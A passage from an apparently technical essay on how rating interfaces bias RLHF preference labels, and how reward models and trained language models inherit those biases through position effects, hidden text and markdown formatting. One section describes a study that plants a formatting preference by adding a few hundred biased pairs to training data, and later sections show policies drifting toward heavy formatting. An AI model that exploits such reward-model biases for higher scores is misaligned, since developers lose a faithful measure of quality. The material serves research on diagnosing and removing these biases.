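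*JEV versus LLMs* repeats comparisons both unchanged and with the order swapped. When the judge received 493 comparisons again unchanged, it picked the same winner 98.6% of the time. Swapping the order reversed 8.8% of verdicts in one study and 8.5% in the other, so order probably caused most of these reversals. The reversals clearly favored one position only in the first study.

*BayesJudge* (2026) showed several language models pairs of summaries in both orders. GPT-4o-mini chose the first position both times on 27 pairs and the second both times on 273. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the counts were 1 and 794. Random guessing could not plausibly produce either split.

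Human raters might remember their first answer when an item is repeated. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether RLHF labels reflect real preferences, recommends placing at least 20 other items before the repeat, and preferably showing it in a separate session. It suggests repeating 5–8% of each person's items. At 50 cents a judgment, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 project. A designer could swap the sides of the two responses in half of those repeats at no further cost.

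They also recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to identify someone who answers at random but not to rank careful raters. With 20 repeats and a true consistency of 80%, a person's score typically varies by nine percentage points by chance. *PARIKSHA* swapped almost 2,000 pairs, far more than it needed to detect a modest bias across the group.

### Two copies of one response

When both panels contain the same text, any lean toward one side is due to position, the answer control or the rater's habits. This lean is probably close to the largest the interface would produce on real pairs.

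The test also directly measures how strongly a slider's starting position pulls answers toward it, because the true preference is zero. If answers average −12.5 when the handle starts at −50 and +12.5 when it starts at +50, the pull is one quarter of the starting value.

Unlike shoppers looking at stockings, raters can easily notice that two texts are identical. Some will then click the nearest button, so the result will reflect the placement of the buttons more than how people read. If there is a tie button, nearly everyone should use it, which makes identical pairs a good attention check but a poor test of position bias.

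A less obvious version of the test is to have one model answer the same prompt twice with the same settings. The two texts will differ, but neither side has an advantage on average if the software assigns the texts to sides at random. Unlike labels for identical texts, these labels can also go into the training data.

### Two versions of the interface

None of these tests would detect a panel that cuts off Y's warning about bleach, because the warning is hidden whichever side Y is on, and hidden in both panels if both show Y. If Y wins 60% of comparisons when raters see its full text and 52% when the warning is hidden, only a comparison with raters who saw the full text would reveal the eight-point drop.

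The best model for such an experiment is a tweet-labeling study, *Annotation Sensitivity*, in which Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of one task. Everyone used the same definitions to decide whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. In each version, three people judged each of the same 3,000 tweets.

| Version | Offensive language | Hate speech |
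|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The layout changed the share of tweets labeled offensive by up to 7.4 percentage points. Annotators who saw a single screen labeled the fewest tweets as hate speech and the fewest as offensive. Kern and colleagues suspect that this design is the most common because it takes the fewest clicks. Annotators were randomly assigned to layouts, so differences between the groups of people are unlikely to explain the result.

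But the experiment can't show which version is more accurate. The single screen may have led people to overlook offensive language, or the separate questions may have encouraged them to find it. A test of two comparison screens would have the same problem unless some pairs had a known answer, such as pairs where one response contains a planted mistake. Comparing the two versions also wouldn't reveal a bias they share.

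Repeating one version of the interface can't replace this test. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the same tweets under 12 task designs. The median kappa was 0.91 between repeats of the same design and 0.76 between different designs. Showing tweets in batches of six instead of one at a time lowered the share labeled offensive by 5.9 percentage points.

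Something similar could happen with human preferences. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in AI responses, showed people the same pairs with and without a label marking the advertisement. Preferences estimated from random halves of the data for each version correlated at 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it. These correlations measure consistency within each version, so they don't show whether the label changed people's preferences a lot or not at all.

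When raters compare AI responses, the designer should decide in advance which response an interface change is likely to affect. If the change is a shorter panel, the designer could measure how often the longer response wins in each version of the interface. Measuring how often each position wins would be useless, because random order keeps that share near 50% in both versions.

Detecting a 3.3-point difference between two versions takes about 3,700 independent judgments per version. The total across both versions is four times that of the simple count, because the experiment estimates two shares instead of comparing one with a known 50%. Using the same pairs in both versions helps because differences between pairs then partly cancel. As with the simple count, collecting many labels from a few people does not replace recruiting more people.

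### A redesign that lowered agreement

Companies often test a new interface by giving it to their existing raters and checking whether they agree with each other more. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) describes a test of this kind at Google with six trained annotators. The new screen was meant to be easier to read, and clicking a word highlighted it wherever it appeared in the article and its summaries.

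Agreement fell from an average kappa of 0.59 with the old interface to 0.46 with the new one. However, the annotators had used the old interface for at least six months. The task had also changed, from picking the best of five summaries to ranking as many of the best as they liked, and each interface apparently had its own batch of 500 documents. Kappa rose to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations with the new interface, which suggests that unfamiliarity explains part of the drop.

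Gooding and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate these causes and call the work a pilot. A better-controlled experiment would have kept the task and documents the same and randomly assigned new annotators to one interface or the other.

Agreement between raters is the wrong measure of interface bias, because a bias they share can raise it. Suppose two responses are equally good and all raters see them in the same order. On a neutral screen, two raters agree half the time and kappa is zero. If the screen gives each rater an independent 70% chance of choosing the left response, they agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Across many such pairs, with left-right placement randomized for each pair, kappa rises to 0.16. Replacing that screen with a neutral one would improve the labels but lower agreement.

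### Consistent people and hidden text

Another common check tests whether each rater is consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues describe four versions: asking the same question later, rewording it, reversing the order of the responses, and comparing a rater's answers to different questions about the same value.

Some raters gave very different scores to the same or nearly the same text. In PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful it would be to answer a prompt, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

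Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. They simulated groups of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the group rated it above 50. The more consistent half of the annotators also gave ratings 13 points higher on average, so filtering by consistency would shift the labels as well as change how noisy they are.

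The 18.6% is hard to interpret because some prompts with close results will flip whenever the group of annotators changes. In an appendix, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half of the annotators remained, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. A useful comparison would remove half the annotators at random.

Their measure of inconsistency also has a weakness. It compares how much a person's ratings vary across prompts on the same theme with how much that person's ratings usually vary. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild from severe cases of a theme can therefore look less consistent than someone who rates them all as harmful. This could explain part of the 13-point gap.

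The main problem with interfaces is that a bias can be perfectly consistent. A rater who never sees Y's warning may give the same answer a week later, when the question is reworded, or when the sides are swapped. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a valid label, and they leave open whether filtering labels for consistency improves reward models.

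### Why asking raters doesn't help

Asking raters whether the layout influenced them would be easier than testing for it, but may be less reliable. Like the stocking shoppers, they may not know, and they may also have reasons to be polite. All six of Gooding and colleagues' annotators said the highlighting tool was useful, but the logs show that one never used it. The researchers suggest that annotators may have felt they had to praise it to keep their jobs.

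*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how well people keep track of their own choices between AI responses. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses side by side. After some choices, a new page showed the response they had selected and asked them to explain why it was better. On four of the 20 trials, the page secretly showed the rejected response instead.

In 91% of these 200 swaps, people didn't mention anything wrong in their explanations. Thirty-nine of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. One person chose an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

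The 91% needs some care, because it doesn't mean that people changed their minds 91% of the time. Language models sorted the explanations by which response they referred to:

| Explanation | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this was the wrong response | 9.0% |
| Matched the response the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Matched the swapped response | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either | 35.5% |

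About a third of the time, people were apparently still explaining their real choice and may have barely looked at the page. Others may have noticed the swap without saying so. Nine people never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. The page showed only one response, and Wu notes that professional platforms often show both, which should make a swap easier to spot.

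The experiment gives designers a reason to distrust two common safeguards. Raters can write convincing reasons for a choice they never made. If a software error attached clicks to the wrong responses, a confirmation page showing only the supposed winner would probably not reveal it.

Wu's experiment provides much less evidence about whether interfaces bias choices. Wu swapped the responses after people had chosen, so the swap did not affect their original choices, which they may have made for good reasons. The experiment did not measure the effect of a left panel, a hidden ending or a slider.

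### Accuracy that hardly moves

Wu also tested whether bad labels can be detected from the reward model's accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it scores the human-preferred response higher. Wu reversed some of the labels in a public dataset of 160,800 training pairs and trained reward models on the result, leaving the test labels unchanged.

Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of the smaller model, DeBERTa, by 0.9 percentage points, reversing 20% lowered it by 2.5, and reversing 30% by 4.5. The reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, fell much faster. DeBERTa's margin halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong, and the margin of a larger model, Gemma, halved at 32.6%.

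Under the Bradley-Terry model, label noise can shrink the score margin without changing accuracy. Suppose 95% of raters prefer X, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.9. If random errors reverse 16.3% of the labels, X wins only 80% of the recorded comparisons, and the difference falls to 1.4. X is still ahead, so accuracy on this pair is unchanged. A smaller margin can therefore be a correct response to noisier labels.

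The damage was clearer when Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, then scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of wrong labels rose. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, the picks were no better than responses chosen at random. Yet even the reward model trained on those labels gave its picks higher scores as it had more responses to choose from.

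Wu could detect even 10% corruption with statistical tests that compared the damaged models with undamaged ones. Most projects can't make this comparison because they have no clean labels.

Randomly reversing labels resembles position bias under random order, which sometimes helps the better response and sometimes hurts it. But a bias that gives one side 53.3% of evenly matched pairs changes at most about 3% of labels, far fewer than it took to halve the margins. Close pairs are more worrying, because when Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest margins, the models lost nearly all their signal, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Position bias also mostly affects close pairs, though an ordinary bias would change only a small fraction of their labels.

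Effects tied to features of the response, by contrast, push ratings in the same direction across pairs. If a screen makes raters favor headings, the reward model's margins won't necessarily shrink, and its accuracy may even rise if the test labels were collected on the same screen.

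## What a reward model learns from a biased interface

A reward model that scores one response at a time takes only text as input, so it can learn an interface bias only if the bias correlates with something in the text. For example, it can learn a preference for headings but can't directly learn one for a side of the screen.

### Position bias without positions

If raters favor the left panel but the software places responses at random, responses with any given feature appear on the left about half the time, so the bias doesn't raise the score of any feature. It does make the reward model learn smaller differences between responses, about 4% smaller if raters choose the left response 60% of the time when the two are equally good.

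Shrinking every difference by the same factor doesn't change which response scores highest. It matters slightly in reinforcement learning. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, give the usual goal of this training, which is to maximize

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{distance from the starting model}$$

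where *β* sets how strongly training resists change. Multiplying all rewards by 0.96 has the same effect as raising *β* by about 4%, so the language model changes a little less. A developer who tunes *β* by trial and error would correct for this without noticing.

Position bias does affect the scores when position correlates with the source of the response. Suppose a company always shows its newer model second, and raters lean toward the second response by 0.13 in log-odds, as they may have in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. If the two models are equally good, the newer one wins 53% of the time. The reward model can learn what the newer model's responses have in common, though not that they were shown second. If they usually open with a summary, the reward model may learn to score responses with that opening about 0.13 higher, and later training would then encourage it.

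A partial imbalance gives the newer model a smaller advantage. If the newer model comes second in 58% of pairs, its advantage is only about 0.13 × (0.58 − 0.42), or 0.02. But with a lean as strong as the 86% in *Copilot Arena*, the newer model would win 56% of even matches under the same imbalance.

A developer who stored the order can add an order term to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} + dz)}\right)$$

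Here *z* is +1 if the chosen response came first and −1 if it came second. The developer estimates *d* along with the reward model, then discards *d* after training. As with rankings, this can't help if the newer model always came second.

The answer scale also affects training if the developer uses the strength of each preference. Wang and colleagues tried two ways to use it, with strengths from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). One requires a larger score difference for stronger preferences. The other multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength, so "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better". On RewardBench, a collection of test pairs for reward models, the model trained with the multiplied loss scored 92.7. The models trained with the ordinary loss and with the larger required differences both scored 91.5.

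Weighting each answer by its strength could also reduce the damage from a slider's starting position. In the earlier example of a slider that starts on the left, raters preferred B by 10 points, but recording only the winners gave A and B one vote each. With this weighting, B gets 20 points and A gets 5, so the reward model still learns that B is better.

### Evaluators that read both responses

Some evaluators take both responses as input together and choose the better one. Their input includes the order, so they can learn a position bias directly.

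*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) describes an example of this. Its evaluator is a small network that reads the internal activity of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped language model that runs the same layers four times for each token. Kirin trained the evaluator on 50,000 human choices between responses, randomly swapping the order of the responses.

The first version of the paper reported 95.2% accuracy, but the preferred response had always come first in the test. When Kirin repeated the test on 8,552 pairs, the evaluator scored 94.9% when the preferred response came first and 19.2% when it came second. In 75.8% of pairs, it chose the first response in both orders.

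To separate the two influences, Kirin splits each score into a content part and an order part. Let *s*(X, Y) be the score when X comes first, with a positive score meaning that the evaluator picks the first response. Then

$$\text{content part} = \frac{s(X,Y) - s(Y,X)}{2} \qquad \text{order part} = \frac{s(X,Y) + s(Y,X)}{2}$$

For example, if *s*(X, Y) is 2.0 and *s*(Y, X) is 0.6, the evaluator picks the first response both times. The content part is 0.7 in favor of X, and the order part is 1.3 in favor of whichever response comes first. In Kirin's test, the order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part.

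The evaluator was right 64.7% of the time when judged by the content part alone. Scoring each pair once in random order would have given only 57.1%, because the order part would still have distorted individual verdicts.

The evaluator can't have learned this bias from the raters' screen, because the random swaps removed any link between coming first and winning. The bias seems to have been a temporary effect of training. The part of the score due to order peaked at an average of 1.26 after the second pass through the data and was close to zero by the fourth, while accuracy on content rose slightly. Kirin's original check of 100 pairs in both orders couldn't detect a constant bias toward one position, because it relied on a correlation, which doesn't change when a constant is added to every score. The scores in the two orders had moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94, which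 looked reassuring at the time.

Wang and colleagues trained a much larger evaluator that reads both responses and writes a justification. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench when they trained it on each pair in both orders, with the label changed to match, and 86.8 when they didn't. Some of that gain may come from twice as many examples. Flipping pairs stops an evaluator from learning that the second response tends to win, but it doesn't correct a label that a rater chose because of position.

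### Picking the best of 16 responses

Biases that follow the response are harder to remove, because both kinds of evaluator can learn to treat them as signs of quality. If a panel hides the advice to use bleach at word 700, raters may choose that response anyway. The reward model then trains on the full text of the winning response, including the bleach advice. If late mistakes never affect raters' choices, training on those choices won't teach the model to score such mistakes lower.

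The software that feeds text to an evaluator can also cut off part of that text. Kirin found that keeping only the first 384 tokens of each conversation left the two conversations identical in 615 of 8,000 pairs, because they differed only after that point. Raters could have seen those differences, which were missing from the evaluator's input.

Developers often have a language model write several responses and keep the one with the highest reward, which is called best-of-*n* selection. Suppose the screen has led the reward model to use

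$$\text{reward} = \text{quality} + 0.5 \times \text{formatting}$$

and that quality and formatting are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting on quality alone would therefore gain 1.77 in quality and leave formatting unchanged.

The reward has a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.118. The selected response gains 1.77/1.118, or about 1.58, in quality and half as much, 0.79, in formatting. Its reward rises by 1.58 + 0.5 × 0.79, or about 1.97. The developer therefore sees a larger gain than an unbiased reward model would show, even though the selected responses are worse than those the unbiased model would select.

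| What the reward contains | Gain in quality | Gain in formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 1.77 | 0 |
| Quality + 0.5 × formatting | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus random error with a standard deviation of 1 | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| Quality + 0.5 × formatting, when formatting varies twice as much | 1.25 | 2.50 |

The third row roughly shows the result with few raters, whose individual errors make the reward less accurate. Adding raters who use the same interface moves the result toward the second row. Quality improves, but formatting still increases by half as much. The factor of 0.5 comes from a preference the raters share, so adding raters only makes the estimate of that preference more precise.

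The last row may be closer to practice. A language model's 16 answers to one question might contain much the same information but differ in whether they use headings and lists. Selection then changes formatting more than quality, even though the reward model gives formatting only half as much weight as quality.

### From a few hundred pairs to a trained model

*From Lists to Emojis* reports experiments on each step from preference labels to a trained language model. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, bold type appeared in 7.6% of preferred responses and 4.5% of rejected ones. For lists, the figures were 38.8% and 31.7%. In a larger dataset judged by GPT-4, bold appeared in 42.8% of preferred responses and 16.8% of rejected ones. As with the French votes, the formatted responses may also have had better content.

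To rule this out for automated judges, the researchers took 200 responses with each feature, removed the feature, and had the judges compare the two versions. The table shows how often the version with the feature won, counting ties as half a win.

| Judge | Bold | Emoji |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 86.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 28.0% |
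| Zephyr | 37.5% | 26.5% |

People didn't take this test, so it can't show whether the judges exaggerate a human preference. The results also vary too much across reward models to support one rule for all of them. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, favored bold less than FsfairX did. But its preference for lists was 84%, up from 68.5% for FsfairX.

The researchers then tested how little data it takes to create such a preference. They started with 71,600 pairs whose labels were based on GPT-4's ratings and removed every pair containing the feature being tested. They added a few pairs that differed only in formatting, always marking the formatted version as preferred, and trained reward models on the result.

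| Added pairs | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Even 0.70% is no more than about 500 pairs. But these pairs were unusually effective because they all expressed the same preference and nothing else in the data contradicted them. A screen that renders markdown would change only some choices, and differences in content would obscure the pattern, but it could affect every formatted pair in the dataset. The experiment therefore can't be used to predict how much bias a particular screen would cause, but it suggests that a consistent preference can matter even when it affects few pairs.

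The researchers then used a reward model trained on both kinds of added pairs to choose among responses from Llama-3-8B. Selecting the highest-scoring of 256 responses instead of taking one raised the share with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

Training a language model with this reward model had a larger effect. The researchers started from a version of Llama-3-8B that rarely used bold and compared offline direct preference optimization (DPO), iterative DPO, and proximal policy optimization (PPO). DPO trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The offline version collects all the responses beforehand, while the iterative version has the updated model write new ones between rounds. PPO also scores new responses during training.

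| Stage | Responses with bold | Responses with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |

The two methods that collect new responses can reinforce the language model's use of bold. As the model uses more bold, more of the collected responses contain it, and the reward model favors those responses again.

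With iterative DPO, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, rose from 10.2% to 33.1%. Its scores on three tests of mathematics and coding changed by less than four points. Some of the higher win rate probably reflects GPT-4's bias toward bold text, though the model may also have become better at following instructions. A comparison model from another project, trained without these added pairs, used bold in 41.5% of its responses. Ordinary preference data can therefore lead to heavy formatting even when no one deliberately adds a bias.

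### What it costs to remove the preference

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) confirms that many reward models rely on formatting. It tested six on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles. On average, the models picked the correct answer 88% of the time when it had the better formatting, 74% when both answers had the same formatting, and 46% when the incorrect answer had the better formatting.

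They also found internal features, mostly in the first few layers, that respond to markdown symbols, including the asterisks around bold text. A rater whose screen renders markdown never sees those asterisks, but the reward model still learns to associate them with winning responses.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on Arena votes in which people had rejected the longer response, although it had at least as much formatting. The models agreed with these votes only 32.8% of the time on average. Any judge that favors length would do badly on pairs chosen this way, so the figure is a poor measure of accuracy on ordinary pairs. But it indicates that these models often favor length and formatting when people don't.

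*From Lists to Emojis* reports that deleting formatted examples removed 57% of the pairs and lowered accuracy on the harder chat questions in RewardBench from 71.4% to 64.4%. It had more success with a reward model that produces two scores, one for quality and one for formatting. The sum of the two predicts the rater's choice, while training discourages the quality score from rising with the number of bold words or list items. The developer then discards the formatting score. This reduced the win rate of bold versions from 89.0% to 50.5% and of list versions from 92.5% to 53.0%. None of the four RewardBench scores fell by more than about one point.

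Other remedies change a reward model's scores or internal activity. Sun and colleagues switch off ten of the features that respond to formatting. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) hold the neurons most closely linked to five style features at typical values, and compare this with simpler corrections for length. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) compares another debiasing method with a correction for length alone. The next table gives the changes in RM-Bench accuracy, in percentage points. The studies used different reward models, so small differences between rows mean little.

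| Remedy | Correct answer better formatted | Same formatting | Incorrect answer better formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off features (Sun and colleagues) | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 |
| Patterning | −13.6 | −1.3 | +12.2 |
| Length-only correction (*Patterning in Practice*) | −41.3 | −3.3 | +30.0 |
| Fixed length penalty (Shinoda and colleagues) | −6.0 | +1.4 | +9.7 |
| Holding neurons fixed (Shinoda and colleagues) | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

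Not all the losses in the first column are damage, because a reward model that ignored formatting would score about the same in all three columns and so would lose the points it had gained from well-formatted correct answers. The middle column is a better measure of damage, and the losses there are small. The length-only correction went too far: the reward model was then right 46.3% of the time when the correct answer had the better formatting and 72.0% when the incorrect one did. Holding neurons fixed avoided losses on this reward model but didn't reduce the bias.

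Some of the benefit can carry over into training. Liu and colleagues edited the final weights of a reward model to reduce its reliance on features such as length and confidence, then used it to train two small language models. Qwen3-4B's responses grew from 274 to 331 words with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of its responses at 4.29 out of 10 with the original and 4.53 with the edited one. For the other language model, the edit shortened responses and left quality almost unchanged. An automated judge may be biased toward certain styles, so human ratings would be a useful check.

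The measured effect of a length penalty also depends on whether the evaluation favors longer responses. In one of Shinoda and colleagues' tests, using a length penalty to label the training data lowered a language model's ordinary AlpacaEval win rate from 47.5% to 40.2% but raised its length-adjusted win rate from 37.5% to 44.5%.

None of these remedies distinguishes between a preference for formatting caused by the screen and one held by readers who find lists useful. To estimate how much of the preference the screen causes, a developer could run the earlier experiment with rendered and stripped versions, train a separate reward model on each set of labels, and have both models score the same stored texts. The difference in how much they reward formatting estimates the effect of rendering.
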